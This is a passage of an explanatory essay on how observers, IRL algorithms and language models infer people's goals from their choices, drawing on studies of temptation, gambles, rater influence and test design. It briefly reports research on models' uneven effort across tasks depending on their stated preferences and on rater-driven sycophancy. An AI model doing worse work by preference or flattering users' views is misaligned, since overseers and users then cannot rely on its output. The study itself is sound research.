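At the start, the cafe looks best, so Alice sets off for it. When she reaches the door of the second donut store, a donut looks better than a meal two steps further on. Evans and colleagues call her Naive because she didn't foresee this change. Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own choices correctly. She knows the short route would end in a donut, so she takes the longer one and reaches the cafe.

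To invert this model, the algorithm considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness, and calculates how probable each is given the route. From Alice's walk it infers that either she behaves very randomly or she is Naive and prefers the cafe, though not by enough to resist the donuts. With the numbers above, the second explanation requires the cafe to be worth between 7 and 12. Beth's detour is more ambiguous if it leads past a noodle shop that is closed that day. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

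The researchers' algorithm differs most clearly from a standard learner when one person eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. The standard learner, which has no term for temptation, infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The researchers' algorithm gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the cafe.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. A group of 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe gave their highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who had not seen such evidence, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both their answers and the algorithm's inferences.

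When 50 people saw the two donut visits and the one cafe visit, 54 per cent said the person preferred the cafe. The researchers take this as agreement with the algorithm's 0.59, but the support is weak because 27 out of 50 is hard to distinguish from an even split, and the share of people who hold a view differs from one observer's confidence in it. Still, about half chose the cafe even though she went there less often, which shows that many observers allow for mistakes in a familiar setting.

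Alice and Beth are invented, so none of this shows that people or the algorithm can correctly infer a real diner's tastes. Evans and colleagues recognise this and call for a standard other than human judgment. Their method also treats what Alice wants from a distance as what she really wants, although she might defend choosing the donut just as sincerely. It can correct only the mistakes its designer has listed. It has no term for overrating small chances, so it would still infer that the lottery player enjoys gambling.

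### What language models expect people to choose

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models predict people's choices between gambles. They used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, from a large collection of human decisions. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers described the two gambles to five models from early 2024 and asked which gamble a person would choose. They then compared the predictions with people's choices and with the rule of always picking the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payout. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step.

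| Predictions by | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's real choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule, so all five models overestimated how closely people follow it. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with real choices. Reasoning therefore made its predictions more accurate, even though it also made them follow the rule far too closely.

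In a follow-up, the researchers told GPT-4o that the chooser was a man or woman of a certain age, or a monkey. Its predictions for the monkey had a correlation of 0.63 with people's actual choices, while those for the men and women had correlations between 0.53 and 0.55.

Two features of the study exaggerate the effect. The researchers told the models that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages them to calculate expected value. The models also had to name one gamble, while the human data were percentages, so even predicting every majority choice correctly would not produce a perfect correlation. The second feature can't explain much of the gap, though. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each gamble, its answers still correlated 0.85 with the rule and only 0.58 with the real percentages.

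People who depart from the rule aren't necessarily making mistakes. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 may just dislike uncertainty. But a model that predicts she will take the gamble is wrong either way, and an assistant that relied on that prediction would misjudge how much risk she wants.

### Agreeing with observers and being right about actors

In the same study, GPT-4o's rankings of the candy cards correlated at 0.97 with the students'. This shows close agreement with observers, but not that GPT-4o was right about the choosers, who were invented and had no true preferences. If a language model and a hundred human observers assumed that the lottery player chose sensibly, they would all conclude that she enjoys gambling, even if she didn't.

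Liu and colleagues connect the two results by arguing that GPT-4o assumes people are rational when it predicts choices and when it interprets them, and that human observers share this assumption. The results fit that account, but the candy cards are a poor test of it. Jern and colleagues found that an observer who expects perfect choices would rank the cards almost the same way as one who allows for mistakes, so they needed another experiment to distinguish the two. The cards also involve no chance or delay, so the mistakes of the lottery player and of Alice can't arise. A high score on them shows that GPT-4o treats choices as evidence of what people like, but not how much it allows for mistakes.

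Liu and colleagues also had no human predictions of the gambles to compare with the models'. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of programmes that encourage healthier behaviour, made that comparison. Language models did about as well as human raters at predicting how people described in short scenarios would behave, but both sets of predictions differed from real behaviour. A developer who had tested the models only against the raters would have missed that difference.

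### More recent models

Nobody appears to have repeated the candy-card test on newer models, but there is more evidence about how newer models choose between gambles themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected value. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. The human figure is low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

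*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.2, which took a gamble 99 per cent of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher than a guaranteed amount and 3 per cent of the time when it was lower. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that switching on a model's reasoning made its choices follow expected value more closely.

These models are more orderly in some kinds of choice than in others. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, a model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. Neither greater size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this effect.

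A model's own choices also don't show what it expects of people, though its choices in the guessing game come closer, because a good player has to predict the others. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play the game against various groups of imaginary opponents. The models chose as if their opponents were more sophisticated than human players assume. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, they often lose for this reason. None of the models recognised that 0 is always a safe choice with two players, so they weren't just repeating the textbook answer. But Alekseenko and colleagues warn against generalising, because language models have played less shrewdly than people in a different game, in which players request money.

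### Whether raters pass the error on

If human observers and language models share an assumption, the models may have learned it from human raters. Suppose raters see the lottery player's purchases and compare two replies from an assistant, one that treats her as a keen gambler and one that explains the odds. If 70 per cent of raters believe she enjoys gambling and prefer the first reply for that reason, a preference model will score it $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85 points, higher. If a language model initially gives each reply half the time, further training at $\beta = 3$ would make it give the first reply 93 per cent of the time, by the formula for sycophancy in the first section.

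The same calculation applies when the raters are right, and training then strengthens a correct inference. So the argument holds only if raters are wrong in the same direction, and notice and reward replies that share their view. Liu and colleagues suggest something like the second condition when they hypothesise that raters' choices teach a model to match people's expectations, while examples written by people may teach it to behave as people do. They did not test this, and there seems to be no study that compares what raters think a user wants with what the user wants, then follows the difference through training.

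The closest evidence comes from *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compared 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, usually trained further on example answers and human preferences. Both models predicted what people did in bargaining, persuasion and other games, and in choices between lotteries. The table shows in how many pairs each kind of model predicted better, leaving out pairs whose answers were unusable or in which both models predicted poorly.

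| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The researchers conclude that alignment teaches a model how people think they should behave. In long games, people retaliate, bluff and return favours, which raters may not approve of, and the aligned models predicted these behaviours poorly. In bargaining, they predicted better in the first round, by 61 pairs to 32, but worse in later rounds, by 82 to 4. In one-round games, their predictions were closer to the choices that are rational under game theory.

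The results for long games support the argument about raters, but the lottery results complicate it. Alignment improved predictions of lottery choices, even though Liu and colleagues found that models' predictions of such choices were too rational. Both findings can be true, because Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart took each model's immediate answer, while the predictions in Liu and colleagues' study became too rational only when the models reasoned first. The comparison also can't separate the influence of raters from that of the example answers.

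Mathematical training may better explain the excess rationality in gambles. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models and found that mathematical training seemed to make them choose as if maximising expected value, while other stages of training made little difference. Developers can mark mathematical answers right or wrong without asking raters which they prefer. A model trained this way may treat predicting someone's choice as a maths problem, which would explain why reasoning had such a large effect on GPT-4o's predictions.

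Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and they conjecture that training on human feedback partly explains this. If they are right, raters may be teaching models to choose irrationally, as people do, as well as to assume that people choose rationally.

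## What the errors share: a wrong model of how the choice was made

To infer a goal from a choice, an observer needs a model of how the choice was made. In each of the six errors, the observer gets a different part of that model wrong.

| Error | What the observer gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating forced behaviour as a sign of attitude | The situation, and how hard it pushed the actor | The docent beside the donation jar |
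| Ignoring a small menu | The choice set | The shop with two flavours |
| Taking the most striking difference for the reason | The prior over weights, meaning how much people tend to care about each feature | Florida's warm winters |
| Seeing a goal where there was none | The assumption that a goal produced the act | The walk to the old office |
| Projecting one's own preferences | The prior over goals, which the observer takes from himself | The designer who loves biscuits |
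| Reading mistakes as preferences | The quality of the choice, meaning how reliably the actor picks what she wants | The lottery ticket |

In terms of Bayes' rule, projection and the extreme-feature error are faults in the prior, and the other four are faults in the forward model. Observing more choices can usually correct a wrong prior if the choices are varied enough. A wrong forward model is harder to correct because more data may only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer, as happened to the robot that watched the peanut shopper.

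It would help if the observer could also learn the forward model from behaviour, but different goals, habits or beliefs can explain the same behaviour. A woman who keeps driving to her old office, for example, may love the place, be acting out of habit or not know that it has closed.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed how deep this problem goes in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe an actor by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the result:

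$$p(R) = \pi$$

Here $\pi$ is what the actor does in every situation. The observer has to work out both terms on the left from $\pi$.

Suppose Mia takes the apple whenever she can have an apple or a biscuit. At least three accounts of her fit perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for an apple | Reward for a biscuit | What an assistant should give her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | An apple |
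| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A biscuit |
| Indifferent: takes apples whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three predict the same choices for the rest of Mia's life, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching her for longer. An observer can fit any reward function to any behaviour in the same way, by assuming a planner that ignores the reward and does whatever the actor did.

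Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

A true account of a person, with all her tastes and biases, becomes an anti-rational account if we put a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner to cancel it. This adds a few characters to the program, however complicated the person is. A strict preference for simplicity might still count against the anti-rational account. If each extra bit halves an account's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But the penalty depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic instruction is "choose the lowest", the true account needs the extra sign.

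A false account can even be much simpler than the true one. One such account takes the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour and assigns a reward of 1 to doing whatever that program would do next. A planner that always takes the immediate reward will reproduce everything she does. According to this account, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included. The account is at most slightly longer than the true one, because the true one also has to produce her behaviour. It may be much shorter, because the true one also has to record which of her actions are mistakes, which doesn't affect what she does. An observer who prefers simple accounts could therefore conclude that the lottery player just wants lottery tickets.

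### What modest assumptions rule out

People don't conclude that Mia hates apples and eats them by mistake, because they know something about each other before they start observing. A machine could start with similar knowledge. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, suggest what it might need. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, since Mia could be consistently anti-rational. They therefore also assume either that she is fairly good at getting what she wants or that the observer already knows what she wants in some tasks.

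Assuming that people are fairly competent rules out the anti-rational twin. It helps much less with the six errors, because the competing explanations all treat people as fairly competent. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But an algorithm that attributes her behaviour to short-sightedness might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant that relied on it might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again. Both explanations assume that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

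Knowing her goals in other tasks would help more. If the observer knows that she wanted to finish three earlier papers on time but missed all three deadlines, he can learn that she underestimates how long papers take. But someone has to supply those goals, and a designer who guesses them from his own goals can reintroduce projection.

Even when an agent is perfectly competent and an observer knows its goal, the observer may not be able to predict its choices in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which people try to predict an AI system. In its example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what outcome the system pursues and that it has correctly learned the effects of both treatments on its usual patients. The system then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes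 their blood pressure. Its past behaviour is compatible with a belief that the second treatment is better for these patients by as much as 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and also with a belief that the first is better by as much as 0.4. To predict its choice, the observer would need to know what the system believes about these patients.

### Which wrong assumptions leave the reward intact

Any forward model of people will be wrong somewhere, so it is useful to know which mistakes are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three most common models, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard for a harmless mistake is that the inferred reward still implies the same best course of action as the true reward, and their stronger standard is that it ranks all possible courses of action in the same order.

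| What the algorithm assumes | Real behaviour that leaves the best course of action intact | Real behaviour that leaves the whole ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| The actor always picks a best action | No departure from the assumption | None |
| The actor is Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour in which she sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a different $\beta$ |
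| The actor maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | The same behaviour with a different bonus |

The Boltzmann formula is therefore much safer than assuming that people choose perfectly. Suppose a woman likes apples best, then biscuits, then crisps. The crisps are within easy reach, so she takes an apple 60 per cent of the time, crisps 25 per cent and a biscuit 15 per cent. An algorithm using the formula would correctly infer that she likes apples best, but would wrongly score crisps above biscuits by $\log(25/15)$, or 0.51. This error does no harm while there are apples, but once they run out, an algorithm choosing for her would pick crisps instead of the biscuit she prefers.

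The condition under which the algorithm still identifies the best action also shows when the six errors do serious damage. If habit took the woman to her old office on only three mornings in ten, the algorithm would still infer that she prefers the shop, but if it took her there on eight, the algorithm would infer that she prefers the office. Overlooking the docent can also reverse a conclusion. A mean visitor whose disposition to give is −1 in log-odds gives 27 per cent of the time when nobody is watching. If a docent's presence adds 1.5 to her log-odds, she gives 62 per cent of the time, and an algorithm that overlooks the docent infers that she likes to give.

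Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models can guarantee the right reward if the algorithm is wrong about how actions change the world or about the actor's discount rate. The discount rate is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose a meal next door is worth 1 to someone and a meal eight steps away is worth 2. If each step multiplies a reward by 0.9, the distant meal counts for 0.86, so she tends to eat next door. An algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.99 explains the same choices by valuing the distant meal at only 0.93. If both restaurants delivered, it would order her the meal from next door, which she likes less. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily.

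These standards are strict because a single difference in the ranking counts as failure, however little it matters. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking, but leave that question to later work.

### How far a small mistake can spread

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how the size of the error in a model of human behaviour affects the size of the error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its divergence from the person's real behaviour. Divergence compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match.

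Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, a model of a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a woman who likes the room cold uses a heating dial that runs from 0 to 1, but has a quirk, a strong pull towards an extremely narrow band at the top. She seldom lands in that band, so a model without the quirk predicts her behaviour almost perfectly. But if an algorithm using that model is given only one setting, and it comes from the band, it will infer that she likes the room hot. To mislead an algorithm given many settings, the quirk would have to affect every one of them, which they think is unlikely in practice.

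Their second result is a guarantee that holds under certain conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

$\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that define the true reward, and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred set. $D$ is the model's average divergence in the situations the person meets, and $c$ measures how clearly behaviour reveals the reward. The squared error in the inferred reward therefore grows at most in proportion to $D$, the error in the model.

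The main condition, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that if raising the reward for chocolate has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Many natural kinds of behaviour meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception. In a grid of nine squares, moving up is the best choice when a certain reward is between 0 and 4, is not the best between 4 and 6, and is the best again between 6 and 10. They also assume that the behaviour would identify a single true reward if the observer had the right model, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

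The constant $c$ matters a lot for correspondence bias. In the donation-jar model, suppose the algorithm's prediction of how often a visitor gives is off by one percentage point. If it predicts 50 per cent and the truth is 51, its estimate of her disposition will be wrong by only 0.04. If it predicts 92 and the truth is 93, the error is 0.14, and with 98 and 99 it is 0.70. When nearly everyone does what the situation demands, a small mistake about the situation can outweigh the little that behaviour reveals about disposition.

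The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive limits on $D$ for particular biases, such as a false belief about how the world works. In their test grids, which have five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and rewards of up to 4, the limit for that bias is 100,000 times the error in the belief. Their experiments are therefore a better guide to what usually happens.

In the grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The algorithm had to infer what the goal was worth while assuming that people had neither bias. In a second set of tests, a simulated pilot landed a spacecraft on a pad whose position the algorithm had to infer. Some pilots misjudged the thrusters,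 and others were still learning to fly. In all the tests, a small error in the algorithm's model of the person led to a small error in the reward it inferred.

Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the algorithm models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the algorithm inferred where the players were trying to land.

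This is encouraging, but the algorithm had only one number to infer each time. It never had to work out how much of a choice was due to warmth and how much to pay, or whether someone gambled because they enjoyed it or because they misjudged the odds. The models also moved directly toward human behaviour, whereas a designer who corrects one bias and leaves another in place might not make such steady progress.

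### Learning the bias from data

Because the right forward model is so valuable, a designer might prefer to learn it rather than guess. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that can imitate many ways of planning. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, or were too confident or too cautious about slipping. Each type also had a version that made random mistakes.

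The researchers used each method to infer the rewards, then worked out how well an assistant would do if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. The table gives its average score across all 12 types of people, as a percentage of the best possible score.

| How the algorithm treats bias | Score |
|---|---|
| Assumes that people choose perfectly | 67.0 |
| Assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
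| Learns the bias from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learns the bias without known rewards, starting from a rational planner | 86.4 |
| Learns the bias without known rewards or a rational starting point | 2.6 |

Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one, but the last row shows how much the result depends on the starting assumption. The version in that row was the best at predicting what people would do. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of moves in grids with new walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a rational planner. Yet the assistant scored only 2.6 with the rewards it learned, compared with 88.5 with those the other version learned. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, because a developer who chose between the two versions by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one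 that gave the assistant the much lower score.

The neural network also planned rather poorly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for people who planned perfectly rose from about 87 to 98. Even for biased people who made no random mistakes, the exact calculation did as well or better, scoring between 88 and 99. The researchers conclude that the network's inaccuracy lowered scores more than learning the bias raised them. But the exact calculation failed badly for some people who made random mistakes. It scored under 9 for those who otherwise planned perfectly, and its average over all 12 types of people was only 72.

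This approach could correct the assumption that people choose well, and perhaps the neglect of habits, if the bias works the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues doubt that it does, because people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task. The approach would not reveal a docent or a missing flavour that the task description omits. The experiments also involved no real people.

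### Fitting attention and foresight

A designer who knows roughly what kind of bias to expect can build it into the model and estimate only its strength. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation and false beliefs, and newer work extends the approach to attention and planning.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans around only some of the objects on the road. Whether she notices an object depends on how much it matters to her route and on any habit she may have of noticing or overlooking that kind of object. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may pay little attention to ice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and estimated each driver's biases from 125 short drives. The estimates were good for ice and traffic cones but worse for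 parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even drivers inclined to overlook parked cars had good reason to notice them, so this bias had less effect on how they drove.

The researchers also gave a standard IRL algorithm 100 drives by someone who tends to overlook ice. The algorithm could explain her route only by random choices, a different discount rate or a liking for ice. In its best explanation, the driver behaved much more erratically than the real one and sometimes failed to reach her destination. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the inferred driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second.

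A model of attention could help most with small menus, because it estimates what a person is likely to have noticed, and the peanut shopper never noticed the cheaper packet. It could also help with correspondence bias, since a docent puts no pressure on a visitor who hasn't seen her. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed the rewards were known and left estimating rewards and attention together to future work. Estimating both is harder, because a driver who crosses ice may have overlooked it or may not mind it. The method later recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, from about 12 minutes of driving each, but the rewards were again known.

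In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) estimated both a reward and a bias from human behaviour. In one task, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a motorway. A standard IRL algorithm assumes people plan to the end. Kim and colleagues' method instead trains several planners that share one reward but look different distances ahead, then estimates which planner best describes the person in each situation.

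Their method predicted 65 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 72 per cent in the overtaking task, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for the standard algorithm. The inferred rewards changed much less. For the average participant, the new reward correlated 0.75 with the standard one in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Rewards from two runs of the same method correlated only slightly better, between 0.80 and 0.88. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better account of how people plan, and the results don't show that the new reward is closer to what they wanted. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted even better, at 69 and 79 per cent.

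If it works, modelling foresight would correct one mistake observers make when they assume people are rational, which is to read a failure to look ahead as a preference. It wouldn't help with the lottery player, who misjudges small chances.

### Watching the actor in several environments

Several earlier examples required observing people's choices in different circumstances, such as museum visits without the docent. IRL researchers have generalized this idea. Someone who always avoids a muddy road may dislike mud, or the road may lead nowhere she wants to go. If the mud dries or the road is rerouted, her choices help show which explanation is right.

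Earlier theoretical work found that watching an actor in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward she is pursuing. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the environments. Its algorithm first tries each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one where a demonstration should give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. In the experiments, it needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well in all the environments.

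These guarantees assume that the actor chooses well, apart from a known amount of randomness. If she doesn't, the method makes an additional error proportional to how badly she chooses. A learner can therefore use varied environments to infer what a competent actor wants, but not to detect a bias that its model has no term for. A learner that watched the docent come and go but didn't record when she was present still overestimated the visitor's generosity.

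If the model includes the right terms, the most widely useful remedy is to observe choices under varied conditions. This can separate disposition from pressure, warmth from paid friendliness, and habit from deliberate choice. Customers reveal more of their tastes when a shop changes its stock, and observing more choices also weakens a prior that the designer based on himself. Variation can even help in interpreting the lottery player's choices, if the new tickets have different odds.

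Some actors also change over time because they get better at what they do. A user of a film recommender may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that what an observer can infer from such a person depends on how she learns. If he knows only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, he can be sure of learning only which option is best for her. For example, if she settles on thrillers and never watches anything else, her choices don't show whether she prefers comedies to westerns. If she instead moves towards Boltzmann-rational choices, she will keep choosing the other genres now and then, and the observer can work out how much she likes each one.

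Early mistakes do limited harm if the observer watches for long enough. Longer observation therefore helps with the problem of assuming that people choose rationally, but only for mistakes that experience corrects. It doesn't help if Alice walks past the donut store every week and gives in every time.

### Intervening

Some biases also stop people from learning how good their options are. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their own choices. Suppose a diner enjoys 75 per cent of her meals at a restaurant but doesn't register a fifth of the good ones as good, so that in her experience only 60 per cent are. An unbiased diner goes to a restaurant where 60 per cent of the meals are good. If the two start with the same beliefs and make decisions in the same way, their choices will follow exactly the same pattern, and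 an observer who sees only where they eat can never tell which of them is biased. In simulations of such pairs, two machine-learning classifiers and the best possible statistical rule did no better than chance at identifying the biased diner.

The observer could do better if he also knew how good the meals were. When he can't find out, Biechy and colleagues propose that he change how good they are. They consider confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already expects. In one simulation, a user with this bias lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one over 1,000 choices. To detect the bias, the observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a biased one explains the failures away and returns to it. In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types about 90 per cent of the way. A gentler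 version, which let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it, took 27 rounds but imposed an average of fewer than 10 failures on unbiased users.

The same intervention wouldn't expose the diner who overlooks some good meals, because she and the unbiased diner see bad meals the same way. A run of guaranteed good meals should tell them apart, since only she would think some were bad. So the observer has to know what kind of bias he is looking for before choosing the test.

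Intervention could help most with assumed rationality and with habits. For example, making the food unpleasant exposed the rats' habit. Habits also weaken the test for confirmation bias, because a person who returns to a failing option may just be used to it. Removing the docent for a day or adding a flavour to the menu would also be an intervention, and people would probably prefer it to a series of failures.

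Biechy and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users, and they say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real ones. They want a strict ban on developers fabricating outcomes. They say safe tests would need users' consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that users can check themselves.

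## How to test a value-learning system for these errors

A researcher can test whether a value-learning system accounts for social pressure by having it read about two donations by a museum visitor, one made while a docent watches and the other with nobody watching. The system's conclusions about the visitor should differ between the two cases, and a researcher who knows how strongly docents influence people can calculate by how much. The test requires actors whose goals the researcher knows and pairs of cases that differ in only one respect.

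### Where the truth about the actor comes from

Simulated actors are the easiest to work with because the researcher decides what they want and how they choose. But she may write actors whose behavior simply matches the system's assumptions. Testing with a simulated commuter who follows the Boltzmann formula won't reveal what an algorithm using that formula gets wrong about habits. Some actors should therefore follow old routes, overlook options or misjudge odds.

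Real people can report what they think or like, as Reeder and colleagues' essay writers and Hu and colleagues' diners did. It is best to ask essay writers for their views before assigning them a side, because writing the essay might change their minds. Self-reports suit attitudes and tastes better than the causes of behaviour, since people tend to attribute their own habits to moods. Dishonest reports distort the results less if the researcher assigns the constraint at random, because both groups should then be equally dishonest on average.

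Language models can also play the actors. A researcher can tell a model to care only about the environment, then easily put the same character through many situations. But the model may not act on the priorities it has been given. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this with three open models and 24 sets of instructions. Some sets, for example, told the model to care only about its own earnings, and others told it to care equally about money and the environment. The models played three games about contributing to a common good or sharing a limited resource, and the paper estimated from their choices how much weight they gave to each outcome.

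The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but did not reflect finer differences. Characters meant to give money a weight of one third averaged 0.47, and those meant to give it a half averaged 0.48. Characters with purely environmental priorities gave the environment a weight of 0.985 in a game about averting a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game about a limited resource. Part of that gap may arise because restraint in the resource game can also raise a player's own earnings, which makes the motive harder to infer. Estimation error can't explain all the departures from the instructions, because weights fitted to the models' choices predicted their choices in new scenarios better than the intended weights did, even when both predictions allowed for poor planning.

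Asking a model what it prefers is no safer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well, its work won 77 per cent of the time, so the models were able to do better work and the judges were able to recognise it.

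A researcher who uses language models as actors should therefore give them extreme priorities and check that the models act on those priorities in free choices before she adds any constraint. She also can't treat many copies of one model as a population, so a test for projection needs real people's answers as its standard. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had agents state a preference and estimate how many others shared it, then compared their estimates with repeated answers from the same model. The agents underestimated agreement by 4 to 19 points, the reverse of the false consensus effect, because copies of a model agree with each other far more than people do.

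### Pairs that differ in one thing

Each of the six errors suggests a pair of cases.

| Error | One version | The other version | What the observer should conclude from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating forced behaviour as a sign of attitude | A trainee reporter chooses to defend a plan | An editor tosses a coin and tells her to defend it | She may not like the plan much |
| Ignoring a small menu | A friend picks chocolate from ten flavours | She picks it from two | She may only dislike the other flavour |
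| Taking the most striking difference for the reason | A woman leaves a cold city for Florida and better pay | She leaves Miami for the same pay rise | The weather hardly mattered |
| Seeing a goal where there was none | A man pours water over a letter | He knocks a glass over it | He probably didn't want to ruin it |
| Projecting one's own preferences | The system itself favours tea | The system favours coffee, with the same facts about the user | The user's taste is the same as before |
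| Reading mistakes as preferences | A woman who knows the odds buys a lottery ticket | She believes the odds are four times better than they are | She may not enjoy gambling |

Everything else should stay the same, including the length of the description. The researcher should also include the opposite behaviour, such as a trainee who attacks the plan, so that any general bias towards one answer cancels out. Each human participant should see only one version, because Hu and colleagues found that people pay more attention to menus when they consider several together. For the same reason, a language model should get each version in a fresh conversation.

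The restaurant example in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* shows why a pair of test cases is more informative than a single case. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, GPT-4o's direct answers gave the right description of the diner's tastes a probability of only 1.2 per cent. When the restaurant was open and she walked away from it, they gave the same description 1.9 per cent, so GPT-4o made almost no use of whether the restaurant was open.

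### The over-attribution score

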